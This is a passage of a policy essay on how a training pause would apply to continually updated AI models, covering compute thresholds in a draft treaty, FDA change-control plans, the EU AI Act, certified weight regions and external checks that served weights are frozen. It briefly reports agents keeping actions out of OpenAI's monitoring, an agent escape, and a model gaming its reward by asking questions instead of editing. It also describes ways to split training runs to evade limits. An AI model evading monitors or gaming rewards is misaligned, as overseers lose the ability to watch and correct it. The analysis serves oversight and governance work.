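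OpenAI's rule that frontier models train without internet access raises the same difficulty. In a live loop, isolated machines can compute the weight updates, but the data comes from agents' sessions on connected computers. The rule forbids the loop if those sessions count as part of training, but the loop complies unchanged if training means only computing the updates. OpenAI wrote the rule for its own research environment, where both steps take place.

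Monitoring could make live use safer, and OpenAI already applies some of it to customers. OpenAI says in its September post that Astra's monitor can pause a task in ChatGPT or its coding product Codex and ask the user to review an action. Monitoring live use to research standards could take a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring in its research systems adds about 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers. At that rate, the hypothetical model described earlier, which uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day to serve customers, would need 4 × 10²² FLOP a day for monitoring, or about 67 times as much as its nightly training.

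### What outsiders could confirm

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, had unusually close access to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. They were not checking whether training had stopped. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, using OpenAI's devices on its premises. The groups published a summary on 22 October.

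METR's reviewers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated only 75 to 94 per cent of relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. The review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and the visit ended 40 days before the September escape.

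OpenAI also had some control over what the public learned. It received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers said they expected more openness in future reviews.

While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. This result is easier to check because, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the Brotli project has released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI searched seriously for weaknesses, though it could have done so without pausing training.

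The rest, including the dates of the pauses, which runs stopped, and whether any training continued under another name, depends largely on OpenAI's word. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, but that doesn't confirm what OpenAI stopped. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misreported its pauses. It had commercial reasons to avoid them, and it said its stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to research. Outsiders would need technical checks to confirm a stop, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such checks for its own pause, though Anthropic says it wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

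Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because a company has to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Axios cautions that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. A voluntary commitment can also be withdrawn before it is needed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. A binding rule would be harder to withdraw, but its drafters would have to define training before they knew which fault or kind of model would test the definition.

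## A draft treaty's definition of a training run, applied to continual updates

In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a full draft treaty with notes on each article and a definition of training meant to be binding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. A model that learns from its users is an awkward case for such a treaty, because customers supply training data by using the model.

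The team accepts that governments are not ready to sign. It calls its numbers best guesses and leaves many details to annexes that nobody has written yet, so gaps are to be expected. They are still worth examining because anyone drafting a pause would have to fill them.

### Three thresholds

The draft measures training in FLOP and sets three limits.

| Threshold | What it covers | Effect above the threshold |
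|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | The developer must report the run and get approval before starting |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training, including all training of models older than the treaty | Ban |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Ban |

Developers need no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach that level and two years to reach 10²⁴. The highest threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, took about three times as much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold by mid-2025.

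The treaty limits post-training separately because of those older models. Many of them have open weights, and a treaty cannot stop people from using files they have already downloaded. The team thinks the treaty can prevent "large modifications" to them, since these need a lot of computation.

To get approval, the developer must hand over its training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can later ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

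### Which kinds of updating count as training

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Its examples include fine-tuning and RL. The definition applies whether or not the model is already on sale and regardless of who supplies the data, so Composer's live loop counts as a training run. The updates are also post-training, so the 10²³ limit applies to them.

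The definition depends on what a computation does to the weights, so it is hard to avoid by technical means. In-cell learning leaves the released file unchanged but optimizes the weights the model runs on. The self-editing model in the November 2026 preprint had no training software, but it searched for weights that would give better answers, which fits "other search/learning methods" well enough.

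Test-time training also counts, since the model takes gradient steps on its own weights as it reads. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest model that Tandon and colleagues built uses at most 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read a text of 128,000 tokens, over four million times less than the lowest threshold. If each conversation is a separate run, the treaty's definition covers test-time training, but its limits would not affect it in practice.

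External memory falls outside the definition because no weights change. Article II also excludes methods "such as prompting" from the methods used to create frontier models, and the notes a system saves and later rereads are a kind of prompt. A company could therefore build up a shared library of lessons without reporting anything. Scher and colleagues expect some progress of this kind. In their notes to Article XIII, they task the technical body with watching for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. The body could respond by lowering the training thresholds, but that would only slow later models and would not reverse the old model's gains.

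### No rule for where a run ends

All three thresholds apply to a single run. The draft has no rule for when one run ends and the next begins or for adding successive runs together, either in Article IV and its notes or in the later articles.

Parts of Article IV fit the view that each five-hour cycle is a run of its own. The developer has to estimate the total FLOP in advance and provide the "final trained model" on request, which implies that a run has a planned end. Each cycle ends with a checkpoint, while the loop as a whole has no planned end.

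The case for treating the whole loop as one run is stronger. The loop repeatedly applies the same procedure to the same weights. The draft's examples of training include iterative self-play, which also alternates between producing data and updating the weights over many rounds. Treating the loop as one run also fits the purpose of the post-training limit, because a modification made in a hundred steps can be as large as one made all at once.

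If the compute from separate runs is never added together, a developer can evade every threshold by splitting up its training. To train a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP, it could stop at a saved checkpoint every so often and call the next stretch a new run. Just over a hundred stretches, each slightly below 10²² FLOP, would produce the forbidden model without the developer having to report any of them, which the team cannot have intended.

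Two other articles deal with evasion, but neither settles the matter. Article V covers hardware, forbidding countries to break up clusters of chips to escape monitoring. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", which might cover someone who deliberately split a pre-training run. It fits Composer poorly, because a live loop is already split into cycles, and Cursor keeps them short to get fresh data rather than to avoid the limit.

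The uncertainty would matter more in this treaty than in most regulations. Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent disputes over interpretation, but they do so only if both sides agree on what to count. Under Article II, unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and Article XII allows other countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the facilities. Chinese inspectors might conclude that an American company had passed a threshold while the company believed it had nothing to report. The accused country would have five days to explain itself, and in that time a five-hour loop could complete 24 more cycles.

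### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, because Cursor has not published how many tokens it trains on in each cycle beyond saying "billions". Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, has about 32 billion active parameters. Suppose each cycle trains on 5 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, one cycle then takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold, so the treaty would never apply if each cycle were counted separately. At 4.8 cycles a day, however, the total passes 10²² FLOP in a little over two days and the 10²³ limit on post-training in about 22 days. In a year it reaches 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

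The 5 billion token figure affects the dates but not the general result. With 1 billion tokens per cycle, the sum would reach 10²³ in about three and a half months, and with 20 billion, in five or six days.

The sum also depends on whether it includes the computation that produced the data. By the rule of thumb for generation, this came to

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This adds a third, for a total of 1.28 × 10²¹ FLOP per cycle, and brings the loop to the post-training limit in about 16 days instead of 22. The case for counting it is strong in simulated RL, because the model makes those attempts only to learn from them. The case is weaker in live use, because customers would have run the model anyway. A treaty would also need a rule for sessions that the company collects but discards. If Cursor trained on only a fifth of the tokens, generating all of them would take more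 compute than the training.

Lowering the thresholds would be a poor substitute for adding up the compute used across cycles. To cover a single cycle, the treaty would have to set its approval threshold below 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The 16 chips mentioned earlier could perform that much computation in about 17 hours, so many university groups would need American and Chinese inspectors for an overnight experiment. Cursor could then get back under the threshold by training on half as much data twice as often.

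The loop would be hard to keep secret. The same 16 chips are too slow to finish a cycle's training in five hours, and the draft requires any larger cluster to be in a declared, monitored facility. The technical body would probably know about the updates, but it would have no clear right to require approval for them.

### Training data that does not exist yet

If the treaty did add the cycles together, the loop would need approval by its third day. Article IV requires the developer to report all the training data before the run starts, but most of that data would not exist yet. The tenth day's sessions come from users reacting to the ninth day's weights, so Cursor could not supply them in advance.

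RL in simulation has a milder form of the same problem, since the model produces its attempts during the run. But the developer can give inspectors the tasks, tools and scoring program, and the inspectors can run them to see what kind of data they produce. A developer who updates a model on live use can't provide an equivalent, because the data depends on what future customers do.

The company could get around this by collecting the data first. It would keep the weights fixed for a week so that the sessions stayed fresh, then report them, wait for approval and train. In the example, a week of data is 168 billion tokens, and training on it would take 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. A run of that size needs approval by itself, so a report would be due whether or not cycles are added together.

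This would work, but it would turn the live loop into weekly retraining. It would also give inspectors access to programmers' private code and conversations. Scher and colleagues provide for supervised access, logging and protection against copying, and expect that the data will sometimes include trade secrets. Inspectors would have to rely on software and samples, because one person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 28 years to read a single five-hour batch.

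Article IV has a provision that might allow a faster pace. When the technical body approves a run, it also approves a set of small modifications to the training procedure, which the developer can make during the run and report as it makes them. A generous official could treat each new batch of user data as one of these modifications if it came from an agreed source, passed an agreed filter and stayed below an agreed size. However, the provision covers changes to the procedure, while the article lists data separately, and "small" is not defined.

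Approving a set of changes in advance would also help least when something went wrong. When Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, Cursor had to change the reward function. Nobody had foreseen the problem, so that change could not have been listed beforehand. Under the draft, Cursor would have had to stop the loop and apply again, unless the approved set was so broad that the approval meant little.

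The technical body can also grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director considers safe, though the United States or China can veto them. A carve-out can make approval the default for runs between the monitoring threshold and the ban, and can even permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. A carve-out would suit a car's vision system that keeps learning from the road. A coding agent is a much harder case, because programming is a large part of AI research, and the team's notes list automating that research as a danger to look for in training data. A system that qualifies for a carve-out may also be different after a thousand updates, so the carve-out would need regular review.

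### Aguirre's running total

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people, proposes a counting rule that avoids the question of where a run ends. The training compute of a fine-tuned model is

compute of the base model + compute of the fine-tuning + compute used to prepare the data

Each new version starts with the previous version's total, so Composer's total would rise every five hours. This would happen whether or not anyone called a cycle a run, because the total is counted per model.

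This rule rests on Aguirre's general definition, which counts every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. An update from last March counts because today's weights depend on it. If developers train a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the large one. A company therefore cannot reset this total by training a new network to imitate the old model.

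The rule has exceptions that a company running a live loop could exploit. Trial models that people reject do not count towards the model they keep. This reasonably avoids penalising a developer for discarding a bad update, but a company could train ten versions in every cycle, keep the best and report a tenth of the computation, even though the selection itself improves the model. The count also stops at any point where a person has made a significant change to the input. Almost every Composer session mixes the model's output with a programmer's instructions and corrections, so Cursor could argue that the computation behind the sessions does not count, leaving only the weight updates.

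The larger difficulty is that a running total works only with a suitable limit. Suppose the base model in the example trained on 30 trillion tokens. The total would start at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the loop, including data generation, would add 2.2 × 10²⁴ a year. At that rate, the total would not reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for centuries. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ is too low, because the base model exceeds it before the first update.

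*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set no compute limits because they deal with verification. The others include one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. The table applies their bans to the example, counting both the updates and the data generation.

| Proposal | Ban above | Time to reach it, updates alone | Time to reach it, with the base model |
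|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10²³ FLOP | 16 days | Does not apply |
| Scher and colleagues, any training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 months | Already over |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 450 years | About 440 years |

The MIRI draft is the only one of the eight with a FLOP limit for post-training, and that limit alone would affect the loop within weeks. A cap on total compute is a clumsy way to restrict updates, because the original training uses far more compute than they do. The example loop adds less than a thousandth of the base model's compute in its first half-day. The same cap also has to be high enough to permit whatever models the drafters are willing to allow.

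Miotti and colleagues also require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold. This could cover an update that needs hardly any compute. But a large capability gain could still escape the requirement if it were split across many updates, since the gain from one five-hour cycle would usually be too small to measure. Like the test gate for small updates, the licence requirement would need to measure gains against a fixed earlier version.

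### Adding up by lineage or by calendar period

The MIRI draft's separate limit and Aguirre's running total would work better together than either does alone. A combined rule would add up only the training done after the base model and forbid further updates once the total reached a fixed budget. The drafters would still have to decide whose updates count toward the same total.

They could follow the lineage of the weights. Each new version would start with its parent's compute tally and add the compute used to update it. This works well for temporary changes. The hypothetical service described earlier, in which test-time training used up to 10²³ FLOP a day, would exhaust the post-training limit within about a day if an official added all its conversations together. If the official followed lineage instead, each conversation would start from the same released weights, and its tally would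 disappear at the reset. Going back to an older checkpoint would also restore the older tally, so a bad update would no longer count against a company's limit once the company had undone it.

A company can get around a limit counted by lineage by starting a new line. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, which would have reset its compute count to zero. If Cursor trained the new model on the old one's sessions, Aguirre's rule could count some of the old model's compute toward the new one, but it could not account for what Cursor's engineers had learned about designing rewards. A company might also keep ten branches of one model, each trained for a different kind of programming with its own compute budget, and send each request to the most suitable branch. The rule would need to count branches together when they serve the same product.

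Another drawback of a model's lifetime budget is that it runs out. The example loop would have to stop permanently after 16 to 22 days, and the company could not then train the model even to repair a fault.

Counting compute by calendar period avoids this problem. A company might be allowed to use 10²² FLOP on updates in any 30 days. In the example, that would allow seven to ten cycles instead of 144, or roughly one every three or four days, and the allowance would continue indefinitely. The limit would also be simple to supervise, because Aguirre already proposes that companies begin with quarterly estimates of their compute.

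But a monthly allowance slows learning without stopping it. After a year, the company would have used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the MIRI draft allows for post-training. The same compute would also achieve more each year as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, the third year's allowance would be equivalent to nine times the first year's, though the treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend. Firms would also have an incentive to set up subsidiaries if each company got an allowance, or to sell the same model under several names if each product did.

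A treaty could limit compute both per month and over the life of a model lineage. If the limits were 10²² FLOP every 30 days and 10²³ FLOP per lineage, a company using its full monthly budget could keep correcting its model for ten months before it had to ask for more. Restarting from the base model would renew the lifetime budget, but not the monthly one if that budget applied to the company as a whole.

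Any compute budget will favour methods that use less compute to change a model. Training a LoRA add-on takes about a third less compute per token than updating all the weights, because the program does not compute changes to the frozen ones. A budget would probably do little to prevent an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. This reason is weaker for updates to a released model, because the previous version already exists, each update changes it only a little, and testers can compare the two before training goes much further. A regulator could therefore use the tally to decide when a model is due for testing as well as when its training has to stop. In the example, an outside assessment after every 10²³ FLOP would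 be due every 16 to 22 days of training, about as long as the three weeks of testing assumed earlier. The company would have to freeze the weights during testing, so a loop under this rule would be paused roughly half the time.

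## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

The draft treaty would let officials approve small modifications along with a training run, but it does not define "small". Medical device regulators have worked for years on a similar problem with products that doctors already use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a diagnostic program together with a written plan for its later versions. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for systems that continue to learn. A training pause could likewise allow only the updates that a regulator had approved in advance.

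### From locked algorithms to change plans

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to apply again. This works better for a hip implant than for a program that could improve with every scan it processes.

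In an April 2019 discussion paper, FDA distinguished locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from adaptive ones, which keep learning during use. An adaptive algorithm might give a different result for the same scan a month later. The AI devices FDA had authorized before the paper typically used locked algorithms. To accommodate adaptive ones, the paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

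The distinction between locked and adaptive devices is now a matter of degree. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers how often they expect to update a device. This can range from once a year or less, which leaves the device mostly locked, to continuously as it processes new data. Manufacturers also have to state whether people or software will make the changes, and whether all copies will change in the same way. One hospital's copy could adapt to its own patients, for example, if the plan explained which local conditions justified this.

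### The three parts of a plan

A plan consists of a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps this structure, but the details below follow the December 2024 text.

The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends that it include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical examples are retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age.

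The protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and links every listed change to a test. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control. FDA authorizes the plan as part of the device, so it has to find each listed change acceptable as well as the device itself. If the manufacturer cannot fix the plan's faults, FDA can authorize the device without the plan.

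A plan cannot change what the device is for. FDA also considers most changes to which patients or medical conditions the device covers unsuitable for a plan, because the safety of such changes is hard to judge beforehand. If a listed change fails its test, or the manufacturer makes it by a method other than the one in the plan, releasing it will probably require a new application. Releasing it without a required application can make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond by seeking a seizure or an injunction.

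Revising the plan usually requires a new application too, so a manufacturer cannot widen its own permissions as it goes along.

Another rule limits gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version FDA reviewed, without the updates made since then under the plan. This prevents a series of unreviewed updates from becoming the standard for the next product.

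### Fibresolve's plan and its first reported update

Imvaria's Fibresolve program examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from over 200 related diseases. It labels each case "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists consider the result alongside other evidence before deciding whether to do invasive tests.

FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024. FDA's clearance letter of 7 November 2025 and the attached summary add a change plan, under which Imvaria may:

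- change the architecture of the model
- train it on new data
- add inputs such as age, sex and lung function, while keeping the scan as an input

After any of these changes, the new version must not perform worse than the old one by more than a set margin on the kinds of statistical test Imvaria used for the original device.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The paper says the plan was part of the original authorization, but FDA's summary presents it as a later addition. Version 2 combines the original network with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The new network was trained on the same group of more than 2,000 patients as version 1. If lung capacity is missing, the program uses version 1.

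The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom it does not flag.

| Measure | Fixed minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% range | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) | 10 points |
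| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) | 10 points |

An update passes the comparison with version 1 only if the whole plausible range for the change is above −10 points. Version 2 met this requirement on both measures. It identified three more of the 83 patients with IPF and gave three fewer false alarms among the other 217. These results are good evidence that the update did no serious damage but weak evidence of an improvement, since differences this small could be due to chance.

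The 10-point margin is generous, at about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity. It reflects the uncertainty in the original result, whose plausible range reached down to 31 per cent. The fixed minimums limit how far losses within the margin can add up over several updates.

A plan that reuses earlier tests also keeps their weaknesses. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the summary of the original review, warns that the test scans date from 2005 to 2018 and may not represent modern equipment. FDA also disagreed with the original study's main criteria. Imvaria had compared the device's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, and its specificity with a fixed figure of 80 per cent. The panel applied a strict definition and identified only 13 per cent of IPF patients. FDA considered this combination unsound because each comparison favoured the device. It authorized Fibresolve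 on the basis of "a small probable benefit" and required a further study after release.

If Imvaria tested each new version on the same 300 patients, it could also end up choosing versions that happen to suit those patients, even without training on their scans. The risk is modest with one update in nine months, but Composer could go through over 1,200 cycles in that time. A developer updating at that pace would need a supply of test questions it had not seen before.

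### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found change control plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, over half of them in radiology. The studies used different samples, so the difference does not show a trend.

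Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and do not know what holds manufacturers back. Perhaps many companies rarely make changes large enough to need a plan. Under a training pause, AI developers would have a much stronger reason to write a plan if they could not update their models without one. The plans would also need checking for completeness, because only 72 per cent of those in the study reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts described above and a way of notifying users.

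It is unclear whether any authorized device installs its own updates without a person releasing them. In December 2024, the FDA said it would consider plans for automatic changes, called this "an evolving area" and suggested that manufacturers set limits on what the software could change. Fibresolve's update was the usual kind, in which people designed, trained and tested a new version. Experience with change plans is therefore a better guide to occasional, supervised updates than to a loop like Composer's.

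### The EU's exemption for planned learning

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

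Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. That documentation must describe the changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

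The Act differs from FDA's approach mainly in who approves the plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it chooses which future changes to exempt. An authority may examine that choice only later. The Act also doesn't limit the number or size of the changes a provider can plan. This would be too weak for a training pause, because developers would be writing their own exemptions.

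Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Suppose a hiring tool learns from how well recruits perform. If it wrongly rejects people from a certain college, it will never receive data showing that they would have done well, and the mistake can persist. Composer had a related problem when Cursor discarded sessions with broken tool calls, because the model's behaviour determined which failures reached the training data.

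None of these duties apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even after those dates, a general model will not be high-risk merely because it is very capable. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so the exemption in Article 43(4) would not normally determine how often a company could update ChatGPT or Composer.

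### Certifying a region of weights

American and European regulators rely on tests, and a test result applies only to the version tested. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes certifying a whole region of possible weights in advance. Any update that stays inside the region keeps the certified property, whatever data or training method produced it. The paper suggests the FDA's change plans as one possible use.

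The property has to be something a program can score from the model's answers, such as its error rate on an earlier task. If φ is the error and δ is the highest error allowed, the region T must satisfy

average φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T

The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check a box, the program sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2. At the final layer, the ranges give a worst case for each test question. A search then makes the box as large as possible while keeping the average worst case acceptable. In later training, any weight that moves past a limit is set back to it.

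Like in-cell learning, this method confines each weight to an interval, but the interval is chosen to preserve a stated property rather than set by rounding.

The guarantee still depends on a sample of test questions. For a score between 0 and 1, the worst-case error on N questions has to be below δ by at least

√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

where β is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. With 10,000 questions and β at 5 per cent, this safety margin is 1.2 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what the model will face in use. If users begin asking different things, the certificate does not cover their requests.

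In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only small networks or small parts of larger ones. For handwritten digits, they used a network with two small convolutional layers and one further layer. For photographs, they used ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, but trained only its final layer after the first task. For language, they used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from large models made by OpenAI and others. These models stayed frozen, and the certificate covered only a single layer added on top to classify hate speech or the sentiment of a review.

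Within these limits, the method often performed about as well as ordinary ways of preventing forgetting, and it added a guarantee. It worked much better when the researchers knew what the model would learn next. In one experiment with digits, a model confined to a basic box reached 20 per cent accuracy on the new task. When the researchers used some data from that task to find which weights needed more room to change, average accuracy rose to 73 per cent, though results varied a lot between runs. This supports planning updates in advance, since a developer that names the next task can get a more useful region.

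Checking a box takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally, and the experiments used two Nvidia L40 GPUs. Finding a good box takes many such steps, and one search was still enlarging its box after 1,000. For the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, checking one box on 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each would take

4 × 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

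or just over 1 per cent of the compute for a nightly update. Even a long search might be affordable for a company that planned to reuse the region for months.

The greater obstacle is that the ranges widen as they pass through more layers. In a deep network, the calculated worst case can be so pessimistic that the early layers have almost no room to change. An agent's behaviour is also harder to score than a single label, because the agent may take thousands of steps, each depending on the last. In principle, a regulator could certify that a model's score on a hacking test stays below a ceiling throughout a region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not attempt this, and their results give little reason to expect it soon for a frontier model.

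### Could a frontier model have a change plan?

Fibresolve has one purpose, and researchers can measure its error because each test patient has a final diagnosis, usually supported by surgical tissue. People use a general model for whatever they like, so a rule that it must keep its intended use rules out almost no updates. No single error rate would capture the effects of an update that improved the model's French but also made it more likely to help with a cyberattack.

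The aims of regulation also differ, since the FDA tries to prevent a device from getting worse, while a pause may be meant to prevent a model from improving. Retraining to improve performance on data from the same kind of users is one of the most common changes in a device plan. Composer's live loop does essentially the same thing, and a pause on capability would probably have to stop it.

A plan for a frontier model would therefore need limits in both directions:

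safety score of new version − safety score of fixed earlier version > −m

dangerous-capability score of new version − the same score for the fixed earlier version < k

Here m is the largest allowed loss of safety and k is the largest allowed gain in dangerous capability. As with Fibresolve, the whole plausible range for each change should fall within its limit, so that a developer cannot pass by running a test too small to detect a change.

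The best reply to the objection about general models is that a regulator can approve a few narrow kinds of change, each with a stated purpose and a measurable result, without approving everything such a model might become. The table shows what such a plan might contain.

| Permitted change | Training material | Test of the change | Main way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a language | General texts and translations, without advanced technical material | Better understanding of the language, and refusals as reliable as in English | The texts teach new skills as well as the language |
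| Updating knowledge | Recent news and laws from named publishers | Correct answers about the changes and about related older facts | Research papers teach new methods along with facts |
| Repairing a security fault | Examples of a demonstrated attack and suitable responses | The attack fails, including in new variations, and ordinary requests still work | The company describes broader training as a repair |

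Each class needs its own test because a general test can miss a narrow fault. Metales and Grabenheinrich's regression test, for example, missed lies about facts it did not cover. Every update should also have to meet the two general limits, because harmless training material can make a model less safe, as happened with the Absolute Zero models.

The security class would offer the clearest benefit during a pause, because the developer could release a repair as soon as it passed the agreed tests, without waiting for a new approval. The case for exempting knowledge updates is weaker, since a model with frozen weights can look up many recent facts in documents.

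A plan like this would still not cover unforeseen faults. A regulator could add a class of changes that restore earlier behaviour, which would allow training only to return a measured behaviour to its level in an approved version. For example, when Composer began asking questions instead of editing code, Cursor could have trained it until the rate of edits returned to normal. The two general limits would still apply, because the training might also change other behaviour.

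An outside body would have to run at least some of the tests, since an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's own checks before the company had to withdraw it. The plan should also have an expiry date and a limit on total training compute. Tests for dangerous abilities are less settled than measures of diagnostic accuracy, and a model that met every limit in January could by December have abilities that the January tests did not measure.

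## Checking from outside that deployed weights are frozen

A company under a weight freeze claims that the model it serves has not changed and that nobody is training a copy of it elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research checked neither claim during their visit to OpenAI. An inspector can test the first claim by querying the served model, because altered weights change its answers. A copy in training need not serve customers, so the inspector has to look at the chips that might be training it.

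### From a hash to an answer

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit changes the hash. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or make another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of its weights on the first day of a freeze without revealing the weights, and cannot later pass off another file as the original.

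A matching hash shows only that the developer still has the original file. Customers may be getting answers from other weights, as in-cell learning makes possible. The inspector has to connect the hash to the answers, which a check by recomputation could do as follows:

1. The developer registers the hash of the exact weights it serves, in the number format it serves them in.
2. It logs every request and answer, along with the system prompt, any saved notes added to the request and the random seed used to pick each token.
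3. Every hour it sends the auditor a hash of the log, so that it cannot rewrite entries later.
4. The auditor picks entries at random, loads the weights, confirms their hash and reruns the entries.
5. If an answer does not match, the auditor investigates.

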